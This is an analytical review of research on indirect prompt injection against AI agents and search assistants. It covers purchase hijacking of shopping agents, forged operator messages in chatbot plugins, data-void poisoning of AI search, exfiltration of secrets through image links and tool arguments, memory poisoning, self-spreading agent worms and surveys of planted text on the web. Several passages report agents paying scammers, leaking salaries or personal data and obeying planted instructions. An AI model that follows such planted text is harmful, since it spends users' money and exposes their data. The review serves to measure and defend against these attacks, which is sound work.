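Some of these purchases are debatable as attacks, though, because the user had told the agent that it could buy another product if the reviews recommended one, and a review did. The researchers defend this wording as the way people really delegate shopping. They also found that one purchase attack succeeded less often when the user gave the agent less freedom. It succeeded in 77.78% of runs with the full request, in 65.97% when the user did not authorise the agent to complete transactions, and in 61.11% without the remarks about being in a hurry.

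### How much does reaching the text matter?

A direct attacker's text is in the context from the start, while an agent has to reach a review before it can read the text planted there. Wang and colleagues measured the effect for a purchase attack on BrowserUse by changing only where the agent began. The attack succeeded in 97.2% of runs when the agent started at the planted text, and in 70.8% when it started at the shop's home page and had to do the full task.

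These two figures allow a rough estimate of how often the agent got to the review. If the attack can succeed only after the agent has read it, then

P(success) = P(reached) × P(success | reached)

When the agent starts at the review, it always reaches the attacker's text, so 97.2% estimates how often the attack succeeds once the text is reached. For the full task, 0.708 = P(reached) × 0.972, which gives P(reached) ≈ 0.73. On this estimate, the agent failed to reach the text in about 27% of runs, and those runs account for more than nine-tenths of the attack's failures.

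The calculation assumes that an agent is equally easy to influence however many steps it has taken. The researchers looked through the runs and thought that the missing successes came from agents failing earlier in the task, which supports the assumption. But an agent that has compared several products may also be harder to sway than one that starts with a single review. The estimate also assumes that no agent bought the attacker's product by chance, and it is based on only one agent and one goal.

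BrowserUse's average rate for all the indirect attacks was 53.42%. If the agent missed the planted text equally often in all of them, the rate among agents that read it would be about 0.534 / 0.73, or 73%. Direct attacks on BrowserUse succeeded in 84.57% of runs, so nearly two-thirds of the gap between direct and indirect attacks would come from agents not reaching the text. That is probably an overestimate, because the correction ignores ordinary failures in the direct attacks. The agent also had to find products and get through the checkout in those runs, and some of them must have failed for that reason.

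The 73% also applies only when a user's request leads the agent to the planted review. Every test task sent the agent to the product with that review and had it read the customer reviews. On a real site, perhaps one shopping agent in 50 would visit that product. An attack that succeeds in 70.8% of visits would affect about 1.4% of all the agents shopping there. Those odds would be useless to a malicious user, but an attacker who plants a review would still affect about 140 of every 10,000 agents.

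### The rank of the message

StakeBench cannot separate the effect of the route from the effect of the wording. Kaya and colleagues came closer in their study of website chatbots by keeping the text the same and changing the role of the message that carried it.

The researchers began with a flaw that gave direct attackers a higher rank than they should have had. In the eight plugins that allowed forgeries, the visitor's browser sent the conversation history with each new message, and the plugin did not check it. A visitor could therefore insert a message that seemed to come from the chatbot or, in seven of the eight, from the operator. The researchers tried this on 300 live websites that used the most popular plugin. When asked for the system prompt without a forged message, 1% of the chatbots revealed it, compared with 56% after a forged operator message.

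Researchers tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a local copy, asking a chatbot that sold water bottles to write a computer program. This was outside its job, although the basic system prompt set no strict limits. The five OpenAI models complied in 98% of runs when the request came in a forged system message, in 52% when it came in a forged assistant message, and never when it came from the user. A stricter system prompt reduced compliance with both kinds of forged message, but it gave little protection against another attack that tried to make the chatbot misuse a tool for sending notifications.

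The indirect experiment used a comment planted on a product page, which told the chatbot to search the web for a rival brand and show the customer the results. The customer asked only about the product, and the researchers worded the comment so that the chatbot would retrieve it when answering. Plugins differ in where they put retrieved text, so the researchers tried several places.

| Where the software put the retrieved text | Success with a basic system prompt | Success with a stricter one |
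|---|---|---|
| At the end of the system prompt | 41% | 35% |
| In a user message | 31% | 38% |
| In an assistant message | 15% | 10% |
| In a tool result | 13% | 6% |

These are averages over the 11 models, with ten runs of each. Models obeyed the comment least often when it came as a tool result, the position developers train them to trust least. The work on role confusion found that style can matter more than markers, but here the label made a large difference even though the style stayed the same. The effect varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 obeyed the comment in nine of ten runs when it was at the end of the system prompt and in one of ten when it came as a tool result, while two of the smaller models did not obey it in any position.

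Seven of the 17 plugins put retrieved text into system messages. On sites that used them, a stranger's review outranked the customer's question to the chatbot.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, and ten runs is a small sample for any single model. The researchers also chose the best of five wordings after trying them on some of the models. But the difference between rows does not depend much on these choices, because every row used the same text.

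### What researchers let the attacker know

A success rate also depends on how much the researchers assume the attacker knows. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) make the most generous assumptions in *May I have your Attention?*. Their attacker has the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), knows about any filters around it, and knows everything else in the context, including the user's request. They call this last assumption "often unrealistic", but it suits their purpose of finding out whether certain defences could be broken at all. A defence that survives such an attacker should also stop a weaker one. A successful attack under these conditions shows only that suitable text exists, and is little evidence of whether a stranger sending an email could find it.

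Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, separate access to the model from knowledge of the user's task. An attacker may have the weights, or may only be able to send the model text and read its answers. Independently of this, the attacker may know the exact task or only what kind of tasks to expect. In the second case, the attacker looks for one text x that works for k typical tasks, by maximising

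P(y₁ | C(f₁, x)) + … + P(y_k | C(f_k, x))

Here fᵢ is the rest of the context in task i, C places the planted text inside it, and yᵢ is the output the attacker wants. With k = 1, this is an attack on a single known task.

The researchers compared two methods of finding the planted text x on 80 pairs of user tasks and attacks from AgentDojo. The first uses the target model's weights to calculate which tokens to swap. The second needs only the target's responses: one language model writes a version of the text, another scores how the agent responded, and the writing model uses the score to improve the next version. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the second method succeeded in 45.2% of attempts and the first in 24.1%, so having the weights did not make up for a less effective search. Against GPT-5, the second method succeeded about 5% of the time.

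Texts designed for a range of tasks worked at least as well as texts designed for one known task. Hofer and colleagues suggest this is partly because the agent's context already contains what the attack needs, such as the names of the tools and how to call them. The attacker can state a goal and let the agent work out the details. Guessing the user's question still matters for getting the text retrieved, as the search experiments showed, but it seems to matter much less after that. The attackers in this study did know how the agent was built and which tools it had.

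An outsider can often find that out for a product that anyone can buy, and may also be able to guess the system prompt. Kaya and colleagues obtained system prompts from 219 of their 300 websites, and 76% of these prompts were close copies of standard templates. Four plugins showed the operator's prompt to visitors in plain text. A company's private agent is harder to learn about, because an outsider may not know which model it uses. Texts designed on one model may fail on another. When Hofer and colleagues tried texts designed on small open models on GPT-5, they failed.

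Feedback may be the most valuable thing a researcher can give an attacker. In *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker does not know the system prompt, the user's request or the weights, but can watch what the agent does. After each attempt, a program records whether the agent carried out the attack, did part of it, detected it or ignored it. A language model then revises the planted text using the full history of attempts. In one set of 120 harmful actions, the open model Qwen3.5-27B never obeyed a plain request. It obeyed 24% of requests disguised with wording taken from earlier attacks, and 67% when the attacker could also revise them, which took fewer than three revisions per target on average. The gains were smaller on 510 AgentDojo cases, where success rose from 33% to 48% on the most vulnerable of four models and from 12% to 18% on the least vulnerable.

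Outsiders usually can't watch a company's agent in this way. An attacker who tries to steal data gets one signal, a request arriving at their own server. If nothing arrives, they can't tell whether the agent ignored the email, recognised the attack or never found the email. With a public product, the attacker can buy an account, plant text for their own agent to read and watch how it responds. The EchoLeak researchers studied Copilot at length before their attack worked. Chen and colleagues tested their method on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running a model from another company, MiniMax, instead of Claude, and fully achieved five of nine goals.

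Practice can also partly make up for being unable to converse with the model. A content writer cannot respond to a refusal by rephrasing the request or leading up to it slowly, as a malicious user can. But the instructions in the invitation to Gemini were written to take effect when the user said thanks, and the hidden text in the Bing demonstration had the chatbot converse with the victim. Both relied on the attacker predicting what an ordinary user would do next, which is easier after watching the same product many times.

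### Does being read make an attack direct?

Many experiments place the hostile text where the model will read it. Pandya and colleagues treat getting it there as a separate problem. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the planted text replaces the entire content of the email, page or document that the agent opens. One could object that these experiments skip the only real difficulty of an indirect attack, which is getting the text to the model, and so in effect measure a direct attack.

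The chatbot study fairly tests this objection, because the planted comment was written to be retrieved whatever label it later received. The comment succeeded less often as a tool result than as a user message, so being read was not all that mattered. With the basic system prompt, it succeeded in 13% of runs as a tool result and 31% as a user message. With the stricter prompt, the figures were 6% and 38%. The objection is closer to the truth for some models than for others. Under the stricter prompt, GPT-4o obeyed the comment in nine of ten runs as a user message and in none as a tool result, while GPT-4.1 mini obeyed it in four as a user message and three as a tool result.

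The assumption also doesn't change whose account the agent is using or what the honest user has asked for. In StakeBench, an agent that started at the planted text almost always bought the attacker's product, which was the kind of product the user wanted. In that case the attacker had about as much influence as a direct attacker could hope for. Attacks with unrelated goals succeeded much less often, which suggests that the user's request still constrains the agent, although the researchers did not repeat those tests with the agent starting at the planted text.

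The objection is right that a success rate measured after the text has reached the model must still be multiplied by the chance that the model reads the text at all. That chance depends on the channel and, in a search, on the wording. Tests that replace the whole document also assume that the attacker controls all of it, but an attacker who posts a review writes only one paragraph among many honest ones.

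A test of the full task can instead understate an agent's vulnerability, because an agent that gets lost before it finds the reviews will look resistant to attack. Wang and colleagues therefore regard their success rates for indirect attacks as a lower bound for more capable agents, which will reach the planted text more often. This holds only if those agents are no better at ignoring that text.

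## What can planted content make a system do, and for how long?

The harm that planted text can do depends on the system's tools and permissions. A search assistant that only writes answers can mislead its user, while an agent with access to a payment tool can also spend the user's money.

Planted content can very easily make chatbots mislead people. Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing an article on his own website that ranked him first among tech reporters at eating hot dogs, based on a championship that does not exist. According to SoylentNews' *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, a repost of his own account, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search tools then told people he was very good at it. India TV News' *AI chatbots can be manipulated with fake content, Google tightens rules* reports that they began doing so in less than 24 hours.

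The table orders the possible effects by what the system must be able to do for each one to occur. All the cases except the hot-dog article come from experiments described earlier.

| Effect | What the system must be able to do | Documented case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false or slanted answer | Read outside text and write an answer | The hot-dog article | Several chatbots repeated the claim |
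| No useful answer | The same | Five documents planted in a search collection for each scientific claim | The share of claims with a relevant document in the top ten fell from 66.3% to 54.7% |
| Disclosure of private data | Read private data, and send or publish something | The issue filed on the Pacman project | The agent published its user's salary |
| An unwanted action | Use tools that change something | The calendar invitation to Gemini | Gemini opened the windows in the user's home |
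| Code execution | Run commands or programs | The emails planted in an Enron mailbox | A group of GPT-4o agents ran the attacker's program in 80% of trials |

The second case is mild because the researchers measured lost documents, not refusals. An attacker who wants a refusal can also plant an instruction not to answer. The order of the rows is a poor guide to harm, since a false answer about the dose of a medicine could hurt someone far more than an open window.

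### Changing the task or changing its result

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026, *Position*) divide the goals of attackers who target web agents into two kinds. In *control-flow hijacking*, the attacker makes the agent take actions that the user's task did not call for, such as signing in to the user's bank and wiring money. In *outcome manipulation*, the agent keeps to the task but the attacker changes the result. In their example, a user wants a watch from a well-known brand, and a seller's planted text gets the agent to buy a copy from a less reputable brand.

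They explain the difference by comparing the task to a computer program with three steps: search for watches, compare them, and buy the best one. A hijacker adds a fourth step, such as posting the customer's address in a review. Someone who manipulates the outcome adds no steps but changes which watch counts as the best. That choice may decide which of the program's existing branches runs next. A defence that fixes the steps in advance can therefore block the extra step, but it can't tell whether the agent chose the right watch.

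Outcome manipulation is not always the less serious attack. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice and planted text changes the account number, the agent makes the one payment requested, but the money goes to a thief. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) similarly distinguishes tool hijack, where the attacker chooses the tool, from parameter manipulation, where the attacker changes only what the agent enters into a legitimate tool call. He found parameter manipulation harder to suppress. His probes of a model's internal activations could detect the decision to obey only as the model wrote the changed value, not while it read the planted text.

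### Text that gives no orders

The hot-dog article made false statements but gave the chatbots no instructions. Nobody else had written about its subject, and researchers call such a subject a data void. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily an attacker can fill one.

Researchers invented 56 harmless falsehoods tied to the 2026 Singapore Airshow, such as a claim that small aircraft are always red. They published one web page about each, waited 25 days, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about it in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. Of the 504 answers, 31% cited the page, used its content or at least listed it as a source. The choice of website mattered most. Pages on a domain more than six years old succeeded in 56% of answers, compared with 29% for pages on new sites that the researchers had submitted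 to Google by hand and none for pages on new sites they had not submitted.

The wording of the question gave users little protection. Sceptical questions lowered the success rate slightly, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. However, answers that cited or used the false page expressed some doubt more often after a sceptical question (41%) than after a neutral one (16%).

The 31% overstates how often a user would be misled, because it includes answers that cited the page with a warning. About 22% of all answers used or cited the page without a warning. The researchers also assumed that someone had already persuaded the user to look up the attacker's topic. A parent who asks which supplements are safe probably won't get the attacker's page about a made-up supplement, though they may if they ask about it by name. But each attacker had only one page, and several pages that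 seem to confirm each other might be more effective.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026; not the Liu of the skills survey), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested subjects with more competition. They first recorded which websites ten English and Chinese AI search services cited most. Many of these sites let new accounts post within minutes. The researchers then published 27 ordinary articles on nine such sites, covering an invented concept, an opinion on a topic people already discussed, and an invented product. Each article contained made-up details that the researchers could recognise in an answer.

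| Subject of the articles | Answers that cited an article | Answers that repeated a made-up detail |
|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 36.4% | 4.7% |

These rates are counted from the day a service first cited an article on the subject, so they exclude services that never did. Across all ten services over the full first week, 17.5% of answers cited an article and 7.5% repeated a detail. Existing material on a subject seems to reduce the effect of the attacker's text, although the three subjects also differed in other ways.

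The product results show that a system can cite a page without repeating its claims. Marketers have run into the same problem. Many companies publish lists of the best products in their field and rank themselves first. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports that Google's AI summaries now cite such lists less often, and that 83% of the AI answers that use one leave out the company that wrote it.

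There is nevertheless a market for this work. Liu and colleagues paid a vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic. The vendor put 13 posts on five websites within 28 minutes of payment. An hour later, Doubao, a Chinese assistant, cited one of the posts and repeated its made-up terms. This was a single purchase on a topic without competition, so it doesn't show what $14 would buy for a real product.

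An attacker can get a name into a research report by commenting on someone else's page. Deep-research agents run many related searches for each report, and the same community pages tend to recur in the results. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* describes a Cornell Tech preprint in which about 13 words planted on such a page put the attacker's chosen name into the report in 38% to 51% of the sessions that retrieved the page. The rate was still 30% to 53% when the words made up less than 4% of what the agent read. The researchers simulated the attack on three open-source agents, so commercial products may respond differently.

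*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested shopping agents in a simulated market where businesses added one of six kinds of manipulation to their descriptions, ranging from old sales tactics, such as creating fear about competitors, to planted instructions. The strongest models largely resisted all six. Some weaker models obeyed the instructions, often sending every payment to the manipulative business. These models also paid such businesses more when they used only the sales tactics.

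A strong model may still be vulnerable to a trick that no human customer would notice. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), researchers subtly altered a picture of a watch made of candy so that an image model's numerical representation of it matched that of an Apple Watch. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, recommended the candy watch and called it "more premium" than its competitors. This was one staged page, so it doesn't show how reliably a seller could repeat the trick.

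### Where persuasion ends and attack begins

Researchers disagree about which of these cases are attacks, because sellers have always tried to influence buyers. Piet and colleagues exclude ordinary misleading content that would also deceive a person. They count a review of $2,000 headphones that tells the agent to ignore the user's $200 budget as an attack, but not favourable reviews added to the second-best pair under $200. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026), by contrast, treats fabricated reviews as the attack. The attacker writes each one to look like the genuine reviews around it and relies on the agent's own reasoning to turn them into a recommendation.

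Other researchers draw the line at whether the text is true. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures in money how far a single sentence in a product description can move an AI shopper. The researchers treated every sentence as true of the product, but acknowledge that a real shop would need to check the facts. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) follows a similar rule. One model rewrites a product's description to appeal to another model that does the buying, but may not invent features or add irrelevant keywords.

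These two tests can give opposite results. In the earlier experiments with a proactive assistant, the seller needed no false facts, only instructions to keep bringing up the product. That seller would pass the truthfulness test, but the instructions exploit the model in a way that would make little sense to a person. A fake review fails the truthfulness test, but Piet and colleagues would leave it out because it could fool a person too.

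Google's spam rules now forbid attempts to "manipulate generative AI responses" in its search engine. Because this rule depends on the purpose of the text, it could cover a page that contains neither instructions nor lies. Search Engine Journal points out that the rule is hard to enforce because planted advice reads like real advice.

The narrower definition used by Piet and colleagues makes sense for someone designing an agent, since no change to the agent's architecture can establish whether a stranger really liked a pair of headphones. But their test of whether a person would also be fooled is hard to apply to AI search. Someone looking at a page of search results can see that a claim's only source is an obscure blog. Guerra and colleagues point out that a written answer hides many of these signs. A reader may believe a claim in an answer that they would have dismissed on the original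 page.

### How private data gets out

An attacker can steal data only if the system has something private in its context and can send it somewhere the attacker can read. Getting the model to mention a secret in its answer isn't enough, because normally only the user sees the answer.

Attackers can use links and images to get a secret out. A web address can contain almost any text, so an attacker can plant instructions for the model to write the address of a picture on the attacker's server, with the secret at the end. The user's browser requests that address when it tries to display the picture, even if the picture doesn't exist, and the attacker reads the secret in the server's log. With an ordinary link, as in the first version of EchoLeak, the user has to click. An agent that can open web pages can make the request itself, as in the ShadowLeak attack.

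A tool call provides another route. The model fills in a tool's arguments from its context, and many applications show the user only the name of the tool or a short summary. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, studied an attack in which the agent does the right task with the right tool but includes personal details that it should have left out. They count a violation when

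present(d, context) ∧ generated(d, f) ∧ ¬allow(s, d, p, r, f)

Here ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The three conditions are that a piece of data *d* was in the context, the model put it in the argument field *f*, and the policy did not allow data from source *s* to go into that field for purpose *p* and recipient *r*. The last condition matters because a policy may let an agent read something but not pass it on. For example, an assistant may need a customer's occupation to direct a support request but have no right to send it to a marketing company.

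In each test, the model had to draft a product offer for an invented customer whose age, gender, income bracket and occupation were in its context. A memo from the attacker claimed that a compliance review required these details. The researchers combined six levels of pressure with four levels of privacy rule and ran each combination once on five models, for 120 sessions in total. In half of the sessions, the model copied at least one protected detail into the arguments. In those sessions, it copied an average of 3.25 of the four details.

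| Privacy rule given to the model | Two DeepSeek models | Three Claude models | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 12 | 8 of 18 | 67% |
| Use as little personal data as possible | 9 of 12 | 9 of 18 | 60% |
| Do not send these four details without authorisation | 5 of 12 | 9 of 18 | 47% |
| The same, and the rule outranks any memo | 0 of 12 | 8 of 18 | 27% |

The overall rate fell steadily as the rule got stricter, but only because of the DeepSeek models. The strictest rule brought their rate to zero but didn't change the total for the Claude models, so an operator who tested it only on DeepSeek would have wrongly concluded that it solved the problem.

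Leak rates ranged from 20.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 75.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku's rate is probably too low, because ten of its 24 responses contained no arguments the software could read, and the researchers counted these as sessions without a leak. Five of the 14 readable responses (36%) leaked.

A user who read only the model's replies would often have had no warning. The researchers searched the replies for language about making an exception to the rules and found none in the 26 DeepSeek sessions that leaked. They also made 60 further calls to check for a subtler leak, in which a model would offer richer customers a more expensive product without stating their income, and found none.

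The study does not show how much the attacker's memo contributed, because the published rates include sessions at the lowest level of pressure, which had no memo, only empty fields for the four details. The researchers also put the rule, the customer's details and the memo into one labelled prompt. In a real attack, the memo would usually arrive in a document or tool result, and the chatbot experiments by Kaya and colleagues suggest that models obey instructions in tool results less often. Dong and colleagues used no real personal data, and their software recorded the arguments without sending them anywhere.

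### How long the effect lasts

Planted text normally loses its influence once it is no longer in the context, but its source may still be there, and deleting the source doesn't always help. Liu and colleagues deleted all their articles eleven days after publishing them. Four days later, when the experiment ended, Doubao was still citing deleted articles on the invented concept, perhaps because it was relying on stored copies.

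An assistant with long-term memory can carry the effect of planted content into other conversations, because it saves notes about its user and adds them to the context later. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page or document could make ChatGPT save false memories. He later planted a memory that made the ChatGPT app for Mac send everything the user typed, and every reply, to his server, even in new conversations. The app sent the text by loading an image whose address contained it. OpenAI fixed the app that September.

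*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack, describes the process with a short formula. Let M_{t−1} be the memory after the previous session and x_t the user's new request. The software then selects

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

where ρ is the retrieval method and c_t is the part of the memory that enters the new context. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a hotel's web page, and planted text on the page says that the user always books through a certain agency. If the assistant saves this, the false preference becomes part of the memory. Weeks later, the user asks for a flight, the software retrieves the note, and the assistant books through the attacker's agency. The attacker's page plays no part in the second conversation, so inspecting what the assistant read that day would reveal nothing.

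*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attackers could plant false memories in AI assistants through documents, web pages and code repositories. The assistants saved the false memories in up to 99.8% of attempts on GPT-5.5 and 95% on Kimi-K2.6. When the software later retrieved a false memory, the assistant took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model.

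For a complete attack, these rates have to be combined with the chance of retrieval:

P(later action) = P(saved) × P(retrieved | saved) × P(action | retrieved)

If an assistant saved 95% of the planted notes, retrieved half of them at a useful moment and acted on 60% of those, the attack would succeed about 29% of the time. The retrieval figure is invented, and the real rate depends on how often the user brings up the subject. A false preference about flights therefore has more chances to work on someone who travels every week.

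Some agents save plans and past actions as well as facts about the user. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes earlier work, Zombie Agents, in which malicious web pages led search agents to save instructions that changed the agents' behaviour when retrieved. An agent that saved and retrieved less would be harder to attack. But *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that saving and retrieving freely also makes agents better at long tasks, so developers have a reason to accept the risk.

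Companies have already tried to influence assistants' memories for advertising. Microsoft (2026) found hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking a button opens an assistant with a prompt already written in the link, including an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, but the count doesn't measure how many assistants saved the instruction or changed their advice. Because the text arrives in the visitor's own message, this is one of the cases between direct and indirect injection.

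More harmful uses of memory are still mostly confined to research. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that the people demonstrating the technique are mainly security researchers, which gives companies time to prepare. But a quiet attack of this kind would be hard to discover, so a lack of known victims is only moderately reassuring.

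### From one agent to another

Planted text can also spread when one agent reads what another writes. In 2024, researchers built Morris II, a worm that targets AI assistants. An infected email contains instructions for the recipient's assistant to carry out a harmful task and to copy the same instructions into the emails it writes. The assistants that read those emails can repeat the process without further action by the attacker. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) also mentions Prompt Infection, in which the instructions pass directly between language models that work together.

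That paper argues that reading can be more dangerous than writing in such systems, because an agent may act on whatever it reads. In computer security, the usual concern is writing. The researchers also found that whether a file can carry a worm depends on where the software places the file's text in the context.

A simple calculation shows when a worm would keep spreading. If each infected agent sends the text to *n* new agents, and each of these becomes infected and passes it on with probability *p*, the average number of new infections is

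R = n × p

With 20 recipients and a 2% chance of infecting each, R is 0.4, and the worm soon dies out. At 10%, R is 2, and the number of infected agents doubles at each step until the worm starts to run out of new agents to infect. A success rate too low for stealing from one chosen victim can therefore be enough for a worm to spread, if agents send enough messages.

Nobody has measured R for agents in everyday use. *AgentWorm* (2026) comes closer than the early demonstrations. It tested a self-spreading attack on OpenClaw agents using five different models, but in a controlled copy of the system with simpler communication. The researchers note that real channels also carry messages from people and other agents, which would make the planted text less prominent, and that some owners restrict what their agent can write or require approval before it runs commands. Researchers built all of these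 worms as demonstrations. A real outbreak might not follow the simple formula, because many agents run the same model with the same default settings, and wording that works on one is likely to work on many others.

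## How common are real attacks?

By late 2025, people had planted text for AI systems on thousands of public web pages, but documented victims are much harder to find. Articles about attacks "in the wild" often mix up three counts: planted texts found, attacks that reached a system in use, and attacks that harmed someone. Planting text on a website completes only the first of the four steps described earlier.

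### A search of 1.2 billion pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They covered 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

Running a machine-learning detector on every page would have cost too much, so the researchers searched for typical phrases, such as an order to ignore previous instructions. They collected these from earlier research and attack demonstrations and swapped in synonyms to produce a list of 3,963 phrases. The search produced 27,860 matches. Many came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so the researchers grouped similar matches, reviewed them by hand, and kept only those that worked as instructions to an AI system. They accepted all matches in HTTP headers, the technical lines a server sends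 before the page, because such phrases have no ordinary reason to be there.

This left 12,075 planted texts on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages per million. An agent that opened 100 random pages a day would come across one about every three and a half years, but ten million such agents would open about 8,000 a day. Real agents don't choose pages at random. Planted text was rarer on the most popular websites, but job listings and shopping sites, where people might well send an agent, had higher rates even among fairly popular sites.

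The true number is higher, because the search could find only explicit instructions worded much like the phrases on the list. It missed text in images, most text in other languages, and pages behind a login. It would also have missed the article about eating hot dogs, which contained no instructions. A web archive doesn't include emails, calendar invitations or private files, so the study can't show how often attackers use those channels.

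### Who plants the text, and why

The websites' own operators wrote 80.6% of the planted texts in Common Crawl. Another 17.6% came from people who supplied content to a platform, such as a job advert or a product listing. Comments and other posts by ordinary users accounted for only 220 texts on 127 pages, about one page in nine million. Few outsiders seem to have used comments for obvious injections, even though it is easy to leave a comment on someone else's site.

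To study the writers' aims, Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 texts from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet servers. They found these texts by searching for the same phrases, so the texts add variety but can't be used to estimate prevalence. A text could have more than one aim.

| Apparent aim | Planted texts | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
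| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The most common text was an instruction to return random numbers. The researchers class this as offensive and a ban on copying as defensive, but a site owner tired of automated copying could have written either. The researchers conclude that most planted text comes from a conflict between website owners and the programs that collect their content. Only 13 of the 15,387 texts were attempts to steal data, and 157 contained destructive commands, such as one to delete a database.

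Much of the text is copied. The texts fall into 363 templates, and 54 of these account for 95% of the texts. A single website can also change the totals. One site had 541 copies of a demand that AI systems cite the site as the authority on its subject, apparently all but one of the texts in that category.

Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained the planted text then. This figure shows how old the texts were, but it is weaker evidence of how long a new one will last. When the researchers revisited pages in January 2026, about a third of the texts they had found in ordinary page elements, such as paragraphs, were gone.

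The planted texts also rarely worked. The researchers took 100 different ones, presented each page in four formats to 13 models, and asked for a summary. The models followed the planted text in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). Small models that received plain text followed it most often, in 8% of runs. The test covered only summaries, and in many runs the planted text had little chance of working. Some models failed because the page was too long for them, and a system that receives only a page's text doesn't get the headers, which contained about half of all the planted texts.

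### Google's 32% and Forcepoint's ten pages

Google also searched Common Crawl for phrases typical of prompt injection, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of the matches, and had people check the results. It found pranks, requests to add helpful context to summaries, attempts to promote businesses or keep AI agents away, and a small number of texts meant to steal data or delete files. Many of the malicious texts looked like experiments by individual website owners. Google saw little sign that attackers were using the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

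News reports repeated Google's figure of a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no count for either month, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The smaller rise could easily be chance, but the larger would be hard to explain that way unless one or two websites had added the same text to hundreds of pages. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the archive, which varies between two and three billion pages a month. The figure is some evidence of growing interest, but it doesn't measure how common malicious text is.

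Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, also gives percentages without totals. In its data, 28.6% of the planted texts were meant to produce irrelevant output and 14.2% were meant to destroy data. Destructive commands made up only about 1% of the texts that Khodayari and colleagues collected. Unit 42's data comes from a company that looks for dangerous websites, which may explain much of the difference.

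Forcepoint described ten texts planted on live websites. One contained step-by-step directions for sending $5,000 through PayPal, another was meant to obtain an API key (a password that programs use), and a third was meant to delete what looked like a backup folder. Others don't look like serious attempts at crime. One had instructions for the AI to write a poem about corn, and another had instructions to credit a blogger, recommend his consulting services and keep repeating the word "cows". The text meant to obtain the key also included an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking puzzle.

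Forcepoint treats all ten as attacks and describes a sequence that ends in a real action, but it doesn't document any agent that followed the instructions. It also suggests that similar wording on several sites is a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found far more repetition but saw no proof of coordination in it. People may have copied a well-known phrase. Help Net Security reported that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

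These companies' findings can't be added together because they overlap. The website with the $5,000 request is also on Unit 42's list, and another site on that list appears again in the next case.

### A three-dollar licence

In summer 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the security company Zscaler, described a website that was plainly meant to make money. The site posed as the documentation for a piece of Python software, and the scammer had filled it with search terms so that an agent helping a programmer might find it. Hidden text told the agent that it could fix an error by buying a $3 developer licence, either by card or by sending about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to the scammer's wallet. The page then displayed a fake licence key.

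Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and ran it in an isolated test environment with no real money and no spending limit. The agent paid with four of the 26 models Zscaler tried: two Llama 3 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

Zscaler's tests show only what its own agent did, although the company says they show "measurable real-world impact". The payments to the scammer's wallet were all larger than the sum the site requested, so they may have come from earlier scams. The wallet's record would not show card payments. The site also asked human visitors for the same money, so a payment of that exact amount would not prove that an agent had made it.

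Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the scammer may have chosen small sums to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. Asking for small sums makes more sense as a criminal plan than asking for $5,000. The scammer also had ten software repositories that linked to similar websites, including the one on Unit 42's list.

A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told AI systems to treat it as the official address. None of the 26 models accepted it when Zscaler also showed them the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake one when it appeared among other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. This suggests that a search assistant is most at risk when it has nothing reliable to compare a page with.

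### What is known about victims

An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), says that the two campaigns Zscaler reported caused financial losses, but Zscaler's report shows none. The entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated. Anyone counting the database's entries would record harm where Zscaler had only found planted text and run a laboratory test.

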